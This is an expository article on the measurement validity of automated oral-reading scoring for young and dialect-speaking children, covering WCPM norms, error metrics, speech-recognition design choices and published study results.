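# Measurement validity of automated speech scoring for young and dialect-speaking children

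## Reading aloud as a test, and what makes a score valid

Automated scoring of oral reading uses software to judge a recording of a child reading aloud. The software compares the recording with the printed text, marks words right or wrong, and reports a score. Sometimes it also flags that the child may be at risk of reading difficulty. Most systems rely on automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into words. Schools use them mainly in the first years of education, when children's pronunciation is still developing, and in classrooms where many children speak a dialect other than standard English. Whether a score means the same thing for these children as for other readers is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score.

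### The one-minute test

The test itself is much older than the software. Researchers at the University of Minnesota developed it in the early 1980s as one of several "curriculum-based measures", tests cheap and quick enough for a teacher to repeat every week or two. As Hasbrouck and Tindal describe it in *An Update to Compiled ORF Norms* (2017), the child reads an unpractised passage for one minute while an examiner follows the text and notes each miscue, a departure from the print that the scoring rules count as an error. Misread and mispronounced words count, as do words that the child leaves out or reads out of order, and so does any word that the examiner has to supply after a three-second pause. The result is a number of words correct per minute (WCPM):

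WCPM = words read correctly ÷ reading time in minutes

A child who reads 62 words in one minute with 5 errors scores 57 words correct per minute. A child who finishes a 90-word passage in 45 seconds with 6 errors scores 84 ÷ 0.75, or 112.

In screening, teachers compare a child's score with those of others in the same grade to see whether the child may need help. In progress monitoring, they plot one child's scores over weeks to see whether the teaching is working. Both uses depend on norms. *Compiled ORF Norms* (Hasbrouck and Tindal, 2017) lists the median for second graders as 50 words read correctly per minute in the fall, 84 in the winter and 100 in the spring. Beginners' scores are much closer together. In the winter of first grade, the median is 29, the 25th percentile 16 and the 10th percentile 9, so a scorer that wrongly rejects seven words can move a child from the 25th percentile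 to the 10th.

WCPM is used as a proxy for more than reading speed. The usual theory is that a reader who recognises words quickly and without effort has attention left for meaning. Oral reading fluency also includes expression (phrasing, stress and intonation that fit the sense). WCPM does not measure expression, and the standard procedure does not ask the child what the passage was about.

Still, the correlations with other reading tests are substantial. A meta-analysis covering grades 1 to 6, *Curriculum-Based Measurement Oral Reading as an indicator of reading achievement* (2009), found a strong overall correlation with standardized reading tests. Shin's dissertation pooled 132 correlations from 61 studies and found that reading aloud correlated more strongly with comprehension scores on state tests than the maze task did, a silent test in which the reader chooses the missing words of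 a passage. *Oral Reading Fluency Assessment* (Valencia, Smith and colleagues, 2010) found a weaker relationship. It cites an older review in which most correlations with comprehension were around .80, but among its own 279 pupils the correlation was .55 in second grade and .48 in fourth and sixth. WCPM accounted for 30% of the variation in comprehension scores in second grade and 23% in the later grades. When the researchers measured speed, accuracy and expression separately and added questions about the passage, the share rose to 41%, 51% and 62%. Differences between the samples probably explain part of the gap between .80 and .50, since a study that mixes weak and strong readers from several grades will find a higher correlation than one that stays within a single grade. Valencia and colleagues concluded that a one-minute WCPM score is "largely a measure of rate". It is therefore a fair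 indicator of reading difficulty in the early grades, where slow word reading often holds children back, but a weaker one later.

Most kindergartners cannot read a passage yet, so screening starts with smaller tasks, such as naming letters or giving their sounds. The Iowa Reading Research Center (2024), summarizing a meta-analysis of early screening measures, reports correlations of about .57 between letter naming and a composite of reading measures from the same period, and .56 between letter sounds and later reading. In these tasks, a human or machine scorer has only one short sound or word to judge at a time.

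Laws in much of the United States now require schools to screen young children for reading difficulty, and often specifically for dyslexia, a persistent difficulty with spelling and with reading words accurately and fluently. A screening score is not enough to diagnose dyslexia, because little teaching, poor hearing or limited English can also produce a low score. Children who score below a set threshold, called the cut score, are counted as at risk and picked out for a closer look.

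Testing children this way takes time, because one adult has to sit with each child, and a law that covers every child in a grade multiplies the sittings. The scores also depend on judgement. In *Making Wrongs Wright*, a thesis on automatic scoring of Dutch children's reading, Van der Velde (2026) argues that teachers' own interpretations partly shape the scores. He cites a study by Harmsen and colleagues that found that word scores for high-stakes tests need at least three raters to be reliable enough. Scoring software is meant to free the teacher, apply one rule to every child and measure things that a busy listener cannot, such as the length of every pause. But the need for several raters also makes the software harder to check, because its scores are usually compared with a human score, called the reference score, and a score from a single person is itself uncertain.

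### From a child's voice to a decision

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) is the main American reference work on testing. It comes from the national associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME); AERA and NCME were consulting their members on a revision in 2026. The 2014 edition rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" because evidence supports, or fails to support, a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, rather than the test itself. The same WCPM score may be good enough for choosing a practice book but not for placing a child in special education.

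On this view validation is the building and testing of an argument. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer that grew out of simulation-based training, sets the argument out as a series of inferences, from an observation to a score, from the score to performance across the whole domain of the test, and from there to performance in real life. Each needs its own evidence. For software that scores a child's reading, the argument has four links:

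- From sound to word judgement: the software must accept the words that the child read correctly and reject those that the child misread. This can fail for five-year-olds alone, if the software rejects "wabbit" for "rabbit" from a child who recognised the word perfectly well.
- From word judgements to score: the rules for counting and timing must turn the judgements into a number that would come out much the same with another passage on another day. Beginners sound words out, stop and start again. A rule that treats a second attempt as an extra error costs them points and costs a fluent reader nothing.
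- From score to reading skill: a higher number must go with better reading. A child who is still learning English may pronounce a passage quickly and correctly while knowing few of its words, in which case the same WCPM stands for less understanding than it would in a classmate.
- From skill to decision: the children below the cut score must be the ones who need help, and the help must do them good. A cut score that works in one population may miss many struggling readers in another.

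Strong evidence for one link does not make up for missing evidence for another. If a company shows that its software's WCPM scores correlate highly with those of human examiners, it has provided some evidence for the first two links but none for the last two.

Good evidence that a score is valid for children in general does not establish that it is valid for a particular group. Suppose software judges 98% of words correctly for nine-tenths of a district's pupils and 90% for the rest. Overall accuracy is 97.2%, which looks excellent, but the error rate for the smaller group is five times that for their classmates. Only separate figures for the two groups would reveal this difference.

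The *Standards* name two problems that can undermine what a score means. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test omits part of what it is meant to measure, as WCPM omits expression. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something the test is not meant to measure affects the score. If a child loses points because the software handles a high voice or an unfamiliar accent poorly, the score partly measures the match between the child's speech and the software, though the school treats it as a measure of reading.

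### Counting a scorer's mistakes

Engineers who build speech recognition usually report its word error rate (WER). They align the software's transcript with a human transcript of the same recording and count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divide by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

If a child says "the little dog ran down to the river" and the software transcribes it as "a little dog ran to the big river", the software has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "down" and inserted "big". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

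WER compares the software's transcript with what the child said, not with the text on the page. Suppose the page has "horse" and the child says "house". If the software transcribes "house", that word adds no error to the WER, and the software can detect the miscue. If it transcribes "horse", the WER barely rises, because this is one error among perhaps a hundred words, but the software misses the mistake the teacher wanted to know about.

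Judging a reading score therefore requires a different count, one that starts from whether the child read each word correctly. A false rejection is a word that the child read correctly and the system marks wrong. A false acceptance is a word that the child misread and the system marks right. From these come two rates. If the thing to detect is a misread word, then

Sensitivity = misread words that the system marks wrong ÷ all misread words

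Specificity = correctly read words that the system marks right ÷ all correctly read words

A researcher may equally well treat correctly read words, rather than misread ones, as the target to detect. Sensitivity and specificity then swap, so a published sensitivity means little unless the reader knows which target was used.

Raw agreement is the share of words that the machine and the human scorer judge the same way. It is the easiest figure to report but also the easiest to misread, because most children read most words correctly. If a child reads 95 of 100 words correctly, a machine that accepts every word will agree with the human on 95% of them while missing all five errors.

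Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, the human marks 95% of words right and the scorer marks 100% right, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. The table compares this scorer (A) with two other invented scorers on the same reading.

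| Scorer | Misread words caught (of 5) | Correct words rejected (of 95) | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | WCPM (true value 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 95% | 80% | 96% | 0.59 | 92 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 90% | 0% | 95% | −0.05 | 95 |

A and B have the same raw agreement, though B catches four of the five misreadings and A catches none. C accepts all five misread words and rejects five that were read correctly, so its mistakes cancel and the WCPM is correct. A teacher who planned a lesson from C's list of errors would have the child practise five words the child already knows. A close match between total scores is therefore weak evidence that the individual word judgements are right, and a product that reports both a score and a list of errors needs evidence for both.

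Kappa depends on how common errors are. If a child misreads 20 words in 100 instead of 5, scorer B's kappa rises from 0.59 to about 0.77, even though its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Two groups of children can therefore have different kappas merely because one group misreads more words.

The same calculations apply to detecting children at risk. Sensitivity is the share of struggling readers whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of other children whom it does not flag. Valencia and colleagues calculated sensitivity for WCPM scores from human examiners, counting children who did poorly on a standardized comprehension test as struggling readers. In second grade, sensitivity was 77% with the cut scores of DIBELS, a widely used set of early reading tests, and 79% with Hasbrouck and Tindal's earlier norms, below the 90% to 95% recommended for a screening test. The samples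 were small, with fewer than a hundred children per grade, and comprehension is a demanding standard for a test of word reading. Even so, an automated scorer that matched a human examiner perfectly would miss the same struggling readers.

### Random and systematic error

Some scoring errors are random. A scraping chair, a tired child or a passage about the child's favourite animal can move a score up or down unpredictably. Other errors are systematic and push the scores of a person or group in the same direction every time. The *Standards* give a wrong answer key as an example. Software that rejects a normal pronunciation whenever it occurs also makes a systematic error.

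Averaging repeated readings reduces only random error. Suppose a child's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 6 words per minute, and the software also scores every reading 5 words per minute too low because of the child's accent. Averaging four passages halves the random variation to 3 words per minute, but the accent still lowers the average by 5, and the school now has more confidence in that score.

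Reliability is the consistency of scores over repetitions of a test, and random error reduces it. Both random and systematic error reduce validity. Software can be extremely reliable in one narrow sense, since many programs give the same recording the same score every time, and still be consistently wrong about some children. The standard error of measurement, which test manuals usually use to express a score's uncertainty, does not normally include systematic error. The *Standards* call for separate reliability estimates for relevant groups where samples are large enough. These estimates are useful, but high reliability in every group would not rule out a constant penalty in one of them.

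### Dialect, race and English-learner status

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular patterns of pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. Everyone speaks one, including people who speak the variety that schools treat as standard. The most important example in research on American children is African American English (AAE), which is spoken by many but not all Black Americans and by some people of other backgrounds.

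AAE follows rules that are often subtle. A speaker may drop the last of two consonants at the end of a word when the vocal cords vibrate for both, as in "cold" ("col'"), or for neither, as in "test" ("tes'"). The same speaker will normally keep the final consonant of "jump", where the vocal cords vibrate for the "m" but not the "p". A careless speaker would not make that distinction. A child who reads "cold" as "col'" may have read the word correctly in their own English, and an examiner's rule against mispronounced words does not specify whose pronunciation is the standard. Speakers also vary in how often they use such features. Researchers express this as dialect density, usually the number of dialect features per word, so six features in a hundred words give a density of 0.06.

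Race, by contrast, is a social category that parents typically report on a school form. English-learner status is a classification that schools make, usually from the language spoken at home and a test of English. Valencia and colleagues, for instance, classified roughly one-third of their pupils as English learners because these children spoke another language and came from homes where people spoke it. A Black child may speak AAE, may speak standard English, or may speak Haitian Creole at home and English at school, and only the last is likely to be an English learner. A white child from Appalachia may speak a dialect that a recognition system handles badly, but results by race or language status would not identify that child as a dialect speaker.

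Schools routinely record race and English-learner status but rarely record dialect, so studies tend to report results only for the first two. A comparison of Black and white children averages together Black children with high dialect density and those who use no AAE features. If the software makes more errors on AAE pronunciation, that average will understate the error rate for children with high dialect density.

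## How software turns a child's reading into a score

Two links in the validity argument depend on the software, which judges each word from the sound and then turns those judgements into a score. Companies seldom publish how their products do this. Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026) point out in *KIRA* that commercial systems do not disclose their recognition methods or test results. They openly describe how their own system, KIRA, a reading screener for kindergarten to second grade, works. Other systems differ in detail but have to solve the same problems.

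### From recording to word count

KIRA first runs a quality check that rejects unusable recordings, then a speech detector that finds the stretches containing a voice. Both can lose a young reader's speech. A child who reads very quietly may fall below the detector's volume threshold. Whispering is even harder to detect because the vocal cords do not vibrate and the sound has no pitch. A neighbour's voice can add words to the transcript that the reader never said. In *An ASR-based tutor for learning to read*, Bai, Tejedor-García and colleagues (2023) started with 1,547 recordings that Dutch children had made at home during the pandemic. They kept 1,132 after removing those that an annotator judged empty, damaged or too noisy.

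The software then cuts the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the energy in each frequency band, producing what are called acoustic features. Vowels appear as peaks in energy at the resonant frequencies of the speaker's vocal tract. Because a child's vocal tract is shorter than an adult's, the peaks for the same vowel lie at higher frequencies, and a model trained on adult speech may match them to a different vowel.

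Next, a recognition model turns the features into words. In the traditional design it has two parts. The acoustic model estimates how well the sound fits a candidate sequence of words, W, and the language model estimates how likely that sequence is in the first place. The software looks for the sequence with the highest product:

P(sound | W) × P(W)

Suppose that when the child from the earlier example says "house" for "horse", the sound fits "house" four times as well. If the language model rates the two words as equally likely, the output is "house" and the software can detect the miscue. If the language model is built from the passage and rates "horse" as a hundred times as likely, the combined score favors "horse" by 100 to 4 and the software misses the miscue. The same weighting gives the correct output when a child does say "horse" but in a voice that the acoustic model matches poorly.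 Newer neural models do not always keep the two parts separate, but they also learn which word sequences are likely.

The software then lines up the recognised words with the printed ones. KIRA does this by finding the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. It counts a printed word outside that series as missing and a recognised word outside it as extra. If a missing word is next to an extra one, it counts the two as a single misreading.

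When a child restarts a word, as in "the rab... rabbit ran", a simple alignment finds an extra word, though most teachers would give full credit. Molenaar, Tejedor-García and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Assessment of Oral Reading Accuracy for Reading Diagnostics*, used an alignment that works backwards from the end of the sentence, so that it reaches the finished word before the false start. Their method credits a word if the child says it in full anywhere in the sentence. This handles self-corrections well, but presumably also gives credit when a child reads a word correctly and then changes it to a wrong one. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Literacy Assessment in West Africa*, counted every repeated word as an error, in both the human and the automated scores. The same recording can therefore earn different scores under the two rules, even if the software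 recognizes every word correctly.

To handle children who sound out a single word ("buh-buh-bear"), KIRA compares the expected sounds with everything the child said and also with the part that matches best, so it can find "bear" at the end. It counts substituting a similar sound, such as /p/ for /b/, as a smaller error than substituting a less similar one, such as /k/ for /b/.

The software must then mark each word right or wrong. In the simplest systems, the alignment determines this. KIRA's detailed report, which works with phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another), can also exclude a word from scoring. It marks a word as omitted if the recogniser finds none of its phonemes, and excludes it as too uncertain if the recogniser finds some but fewer than 60%, so that a faint recording does not count as a reading error. This is sensible, but children tend to mumble words they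 are unsure of, so the excluded words may be the difficult ones.

### Timing and the final score

Calculating words correct per minute (WCPM) also requires a reading time. Henkel and colleagues divided the number of correct words by the length of the whole audio clip, which lowers the score of a child who waits before starting. Other systems time each word. According to Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP Assess Technical Guide*, the company's widely used screener times each word and treats it as a test item. A passage usually takes 90 seconds to four minutes, and the software switches to an easier text if the child struggles.

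Recognition errors may affect timing measures less than word judgements, because a wrongly transcribed word still occupies about the right stretch of the recording. *Can ASR generate valid measures of child reading fluency?* (Harmsen, van Hout and colleagues, 2025) computed 15 measures of phrasing, smoothness and pacing from automatic transcripts of 131 Dutch children and compared them with the same measures from human transcripts. A later Dutch study, *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026), cites this work as evidence that a model with a word error rate above 10% can still give good estimates of fluency.

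An invented example shows how the software combines its word judgements with the reading time. A child reads 50 words in 40 seconds and misreads 4 of them. The software rejects 5 of the 46 words read correctly and accepts 2 of the 4 misread ones.

| | Human scorer | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Words marked right | 46 | 46 − 5 + 2 = 43 |
| Words marked wrong | 4 | 7 |
| WCPM | 46 ÷ 40 × 60 = 69 | 43 ÷ 40 × 60 = 64.5 |

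The two scorers disagree on 7 of 50 words, so word agreement is 86%, but kappa is only 0.29. The teacher's error list contains 7 words, 5 of which the child read correctly.

The total is only 4.5 words per minute too low because the two kinds of error partly cancel. If the software caught all four misread words and still rejected the same five correct ones, word agreement would rise to 90%, but the reported WCPM would fall to 61.5, further from the true value. A developer who tuned the system only to match human totals would therefore have reason to leave the two false acceptances uncorrected. Timing errors also affect the score. If the original software also counted five seconds of silence before the first word, it would report 43 ÷ 45 × 60, or about 57.

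### Free transcription

Developers can use the printed passage at different points in this process. In free transcription, the recogniser produces the most probable words from the sound alone, and a separate program then compares the transcript with the passage.

If the model transcribes the speech without using the passage, a match between the transcript and the passage is strong evidence that the child read it correctly. Lathouwers and colleagues further trained several recognition models on about eight hours of Dutch children's speech and accepted a recording as correctly read only if the transcript matched the text exactly. On quiet recordings, where their best models had a word error rate (WER) of about 5.5%, 98.3% of the accepted recordings had been read correctly, and the method accepted 88.9% of all correct readings. Some of the same children may have been in both the training and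 the test recordings, which would inflate these figures.

Noisy recordings, mostly of single words, gave a very different result. The best WER was 70%, even after the researchers had excluded recordings with marked disfluencies or disputed annotations. On the full noisy set, 99.3% of the readings the method accepted were still correct, but it accepted only 421 of the 1,280 correct readings (33%). A mismatch in such conditions is therefore very weak evidence of a reading error. If a school counted every mismatch as an error, it would mark about two-thirds of the correct readings wrong.

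Free transcription can also leave out a reader's repetitions and stumbles. OpenAI's Whisper, one of the most widely used recognition models, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with existing transcripts, and such transcripts often omit them. Wav2vec 2.0, which is first trained on audio without transcripts, stays closer to the sound. Henkel and colleagues ran both models on recordings of Ghanaian students aged 13 to 18. When one reader said "he locked, he looked", wav2vec 2.0 transcribed both attempts, while Whisper transcribed only "he looked". But wav2vec 2.0 also transcribed "rushing water" as "russian water", so a correctly read word would be scored as an error.

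*Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition* (Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of model on the reading of 71 Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13. Whisper had a lower WER than Wav2Vec2, 9.8% against 13.2%, but it flagged only 0.58 times as many reading errors as the children had made, while Wav2Vec2 flagged 1.85 times as many. Whisper correctly transcribed 93% of the correctly read words but 53% of the misread ones, compared with 90% and 60% for Wav2Vec2. When Whisper failed on a misread attempt, it usually left the attempt out.

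Most of the errors in that count were extra words and fragments, many of them restarts that don't count as errors under Dutch scoring rules. After the researchers removed these restarts, Whisper detected 53% of the remaining miscues and Wav2Vec2 detected 83%. However, only 52% of the miscues Whisper reported and 29% of those Wav2Vec2 reported were real, so neither model would give a teacher a dependable list of errors.

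### Recognition guided by the text

Software can also use the passage during recognition, as a human examiner does while listening. The developer can build the language model from the passage's words or give the passage to a large model as a prompt, which is text the model processes along with the sound. In forced alignment, the software has to fit the printed words to the recording, and it reports where each word falls and how well it matches the sound.

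Molenaar and colleagues ran the clearest test of how the language model affects scoring. They built four systems with the same acoustic model but different language models, and tested them on recordings of 71 Dutch children aged 7 to 11, who had misread 371 of 13,149 words. Agreement in the table is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is on the same scale as kappa.

| Source of the language model | Correct words accepted | Misread words rejected | Agreement |
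|---|---|---|---|
| General Dutch, 150,000 words | 77.3% | 84.2% | .24 |
| The printed text only | 99.5% | 18.2% | .28 |
| Human transcripts of the same recordings | 99.0% | 65.5% | .65 |
| Printed text and transcripts | 99.4% | 55.4% | .63 |

Using the printed text alone instead of the general language model cut false rejections from about 2,900 words to about 64, but raised false acceptances from 59 to 303. With the printed text alone, the system missed four-fifths of the reading errors, yet WER, the engineers' usual measure, improved from 29.6% to 8.3%.

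The two systems with human transcripts did best because their language models included the errors that the children had made. Schools could not use these systems, because someone would have to transcribe each child's reading before the software scored it. A practical alternative may be to give the language model likely misreadings as well as the right words. Bai and colleagues had found a similar effect with two systems that shared an acoustic model. Taking the vocabulary from transcripts of speech instead of the reading material raised the share of misread words rejected from 69% to 87%, while the share of correct words accepted fell only from 84% to 82%. In *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Children's Reading Assessment with Disfluency-aware Language Models*, Vidal, Ferrer and colleagues (2025) likewise built hesitations and broken words into the recognition step for Spanish-speaking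 children.

The trade-off also appears in English with a large modern model. *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (Dietz Smith, Yee and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports results from recordings of 367 children aged 5 to 9. Giving an unmodified, medium-sized Whisper model the passage as a prompt raised the share of correct words it accepted from 65% to 97%, but lowered the share of substituted words it caught from 89% to 52%. The 65% is hard to reconcile with the same model's WER of 9.7% without a prompt, so part of the gain may come from more consistent spelling or formatting, but the fall in detected substitutions is still large.

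The Apple team also tried a "transcriber" that ignored the recording and printed the passage. Its WER was 6.5%, lower than the medium Whisper model's with or without the prompt, but it caught no reading errors.

Prompts have less predictable effects than restricted language models do. In Molenaar and colleagues' results table, giving Whisper the printed text as a prompt raised the share of misread words it rejected from 7% to 42%, and agreement from .01 to .28. They nevertheless write in their discussion that the prompt did not improve agreement. The 7% looks oddly low, because Gao and colleagues used the same version of Whisper without a prompt on recordings from the same collection and detected 64% of substitutions. Differences in alignment probably explain some of this gap.

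Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts*, then tried prompts with deliberate mistakes. A simple program inserted false starts and misspelled fragments into a text to steer Whisper towards writing down stumbles instead of removing them. The three prompts were the passage with one mistake per ten words, the passage with one mistake per word, and unrelated sentences with three mistakes per word. In the table, precision is the share of reported mistakes that were real, recall is another name for sensitivity to mistakes, and F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

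| Method | WER | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, no prompt | 9.4% | .54 | .31 | .39 |
| Passage, 10% mistakes | 13.1% | .37 | .35 | .36 |
| Passage, 100% mistakes | 11.3% | .50 | .71 | .58 |
| Unrelated text, 300% mistakes | 8.1% | .58 | .65 | .61 |
| Unrelated text, then a language model | 5.1% | .76 | .70 | .73 |

The unrelated text worked better as a prompt than the passage, apparently because it conveyed a style of transcription without suggesting particular words. When the passage was the prompt, Whisper sometimes copied the artificial mistakes into its output. In the last row, GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, received the passage aligned with transcripts from both Whisper and a wav2vec2 model and produced a corrected alignment. When it rewrote the transcript without the alignments, recall fell to .32, evidently because it changed many real mistakes back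 into the printed words.

An F1 of .73 is a large improvement, but the system still missed three mistakes in ten, and about a quarter of the mistakes it reported were false. One of its safeguards may also disadvantage weak readers. Whisper sometimes produces text that nobody spoke, so the researchers discarded any prompted transcript that was more than 20% longer or more than 5% shorter than the passage and used the unprompted one. A child who skips a line or repeats many words can also trigger this rule.

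### Verification against a threshold

Speech verification scores a word without transcribing it. The software estimates the likelihood that the recording matches the expected word and marks the word correct if this confidence score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances, so developers can explicitly choose the balance between the two. They might set it low for a tutoring program, because children get discouraged when software rejects words they have read correctly. They have more reason to set it high for a diagnostic test.

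The Dutch tutor that Bai and colleagues studied worked this way, with an acoustic model trained on adult speech. At the threshold that gave the best agreement (kappa = .42), it accepted 88% of the words children read correctly and rejected 57% of those they misread. Half of the words it rejected had been read correctly. Kappa was .46 for sentences but only .27 for isolated words, which screening tests use with the youngest children.

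A threshold works only if misread words receive clearly lower confidence scores than correctly read ones. Molenaar and colleagues forced three of their systems to fit the printed words to the recordings, then compared the confidence scores with whether the child had read each word correctly. The correlation was .15 with the general language model, .18 with the text-only one, and .45 with the one that included the transcripts.

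Confidence scores also depend on the speaker. Suppose two children read equally well, but the second child's voice is less like the training data. The first child's correctly read words receive an average confidence score of 75 out of 100, and the second child's receive an average of 60. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, a threshold of 46 rejects about 3% of the first child's correct words and 18% of the second child's. Lowering the threshold for everyone would help the second child, but it would also let through more of the first child's real errors. Researchers have measured how much the choice of threshold matters in practice, using kindergartners' single-word answers.

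### What larger models change

Large speech models have made it much easier to build a reading scorer, since a developer can start from a free model that already recognises most words, but they still make many errors on children's speech. Dong and colleagues tested seven such models on a public collection of American children's speech. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate (WER) of 38%. Two models that join a speech recogniser to a large language model, IBM's Granite and Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, had WERs of 20% and 29%. The best, Nvidia's Parakeet, had a WER of 13.9%, which further training on children's recordings reduced to 8.8%. Error rates also vary greatly with age. For phonemes, similar training on children's recordings cut the error rate from 42% to 23%, or nearly one sound in four. Dong and colleagues have not yet compared KIRA's phoneme judgements with those of experts.

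Some newer systems also use a language model to do the scoring. In *K-Function* (2025), Llama 3.1 receives a phoneme transcript of the child's reading, the passage, the official scoring guidelines and four human-scored examples, and returns a single score. This approach can handle rules that are awkward to program, such as when to accept a self-correction. But the model works from the transcript, so it cannot recover a sound that the phoneme recogniser got wrong. Its scores also vary from run to run, so the researchers scored each recording five times.

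Audio-language models take in the sound directly. *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs for Multi-Aspect, Multi-Rater L2 Reading-Speech Assessment* (2026) adapts one of them, Qwen2-Audio, to rate second-language learners' reading against a written rubric. Such a rating need not be based on judgements of individual words, so it could cover expression, which words correct per minute (WCPM) omits. Without those word judgements, though, a teacher has less to check. The part of the model that processes the sound also still has to represent a child's speech accurately.

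### Error detection as an alternative to recognition

Some vendors argue that their products avoid the problems of automatic speech recognition (ASR) because they perform a different task. Amira Learning's *Delivering Equity* (2026) states that "Amira is not ASR" and calls it a Reading Error Detection system. The company argues that ordinary ASR makes more errors with unfamiliar accents and dialects because it tries to convert whatever a speaker says into standard text. Amira, it says, already has the text and only has to judge whether the child has decoded the phonemes of each word.

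Other descriptions of the product are less strict, though the name matters less than how the system uses the sound. The company's technical guide refers to "AI-powered speech recognition", and the State of North Dakota's *Amira Learning* page says the tool "marries speech recognition and artificial intelligence".

In the Dutch experiment, giving the software the text reduced false rejections from 23% of correct words to 0.5%, because it no longer had to distinguish the right word from 150,000 others. Text-guided recognition and verification also have this advantage over free transcription. But knowing the text increases false acceptances, whatever the method is called.

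Software that knows the printed text still depends on an acoustic model. To judge whether a child has produced the /r/ in "rabbit", it needs some representation of how /r/ sounds in children's speech, even if it never transcribes a word. Amira Learning describes a "speech-layer training corpus" and more than 100,000 hours of children's recordings, with extra weight on schools where most students are children of colour. Its annotators have instructions not to mark accent or dialect features as errors. These are reasonable ways to fit the model to the children's speech, and they would be unnecessary if the printed text were enough to score a reading.

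The Apple experiment suggests how much that match matters when the software already has the text. With the passage as a prompt, the medium Whisper model wrongly rejected 3.1% of correct words before further training on children's reading and 0.8% afterwards, a drop of about three-quarters. It caught about the same share of substitutions before and after (52% and 51%). The training changed the whole model, so part of the gain may come from better knowledge of typical sentences.

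## How often speech recognition mishears children of different ages

Speech recognition makes more errors with children than with adults, and the most with the youngest children. In June 2025, DrivenData, which runs data-science competitions, tested two open models on recordings of preschool children. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports word error rates (WER) of 40% to 76% for these recordings, compared with 6% to 7% for leading models on adult speech and 8% to 10% for professional human transcribers. A newer model has a WER of 11% for children aged 5 to 7 on DrivenData's own test recordings. The error rate in a school may be very different, because it also depends on the room, the microphone and the task.

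### Why children are harder to recognise

Part of the difficulty is physical. Besides shorter vocal tracts, children have lighter vocal cords, which vibrate faster and make the voice higher. A high voice carries less detail about the vowel because its frequencies are farther apart. A man's voice at 100 vibrations per second has energy at every multiple of 100 Hz, while a child's voice at 300 vibrations per second has energy only at multiples of 300 Hz. If a vowel's peak lies at 450 Hz, the software has to infer it from the energy in the child's voice at 300 Hz and 600 Hz.

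Young children also pronounce words less consistently, and they simplify them in regular ways. DrivenData's examples include "tup" for "cup", "nana" for "banana" and "ephelant" for "elephant". In *Evidence of Phonological Processes in Automatic Recognition of Children's Speech*, an older study of children aged 5 to 9, Fringi, Lehman and Russell compared the sounds that software confused in children's speech with those it confused in adults' speech. The extra confusions in children's speech partly matched the known simplifications, but these explained only a small part of the errors. Adding the childish forms to the software's dictionary would therefore probably leave most errors uncorrected.

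Beginning readers also stop, restart and break words into pieces, which leaves the software less context for settling an unclear sound.

Recordings of children's speech for training are also scarce. In *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz describe a collection of about 515 hours as large for children's speech but small for machine learning. Whisper was trained on more than a thousand times as much audio.

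### Which causes matter most

A six-year-old has a shorter vocal tract than a ten-year-old, pronounces words less steadily and speaks in shorter phrases. Comparing error rates by age alone cannot separate these causes of error. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, tried to separate them using four open models and scripted recordings of about 1,100 children from kindergarten to grade 10.

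For each recording they noted the child's age and gender and the number of words. They also estimated the background noise, the rarity of the words and the quality of the pronunciation. They then drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each presumed cause to its effect. Age, for example, has one arrow to recognition errors and another to pronunciation, which has its own arrow to errors. Finally, they estimated the strength of each arrow as an average causal effect (ACE), the difference in expected errors between two values of the cause:

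ACE = E[errors | cause = x₁] − E[errors | cause = x₀]

The table gives their estimates for substituted words. A negative number means errors fall as the factor increases. The researchers also repeated the analysis after fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. They used My Science Tutor (MyST), which contains 470 hours of pupils in grades 3 to 5 talking with a virtual tutor.

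| Factor | Whisper | Whisper, fine-tuned | Wav2vec 2.0 | Wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More words in the recording | −5.1 | −5.5 | −9.2 | −7.1 |
| Higher age | −3.3 | −3.0 | −4.4 | −2.1 |
| Better pronunciation | −1.3 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Less background noise | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

The number of words in a recording mattered more than the child's age. Children from grade 6 upwards had mostly read single words, and wav2vec 2.0's WER rose from 22% in grade 5 to 65% in grade 6, close to the 67% in kindergarten. Early screening combines the two strongest factors in the table, young age and short responses, because the youngest children answer with single words or sounds.

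These estimates are causal only if the causal graph is correct. Age and length are hard to separate in this collection because the older children read different material. The pronunciation score is also a weak point, because speech software computes it and may give a child with a high voice a low score for a word that any listener would accept.

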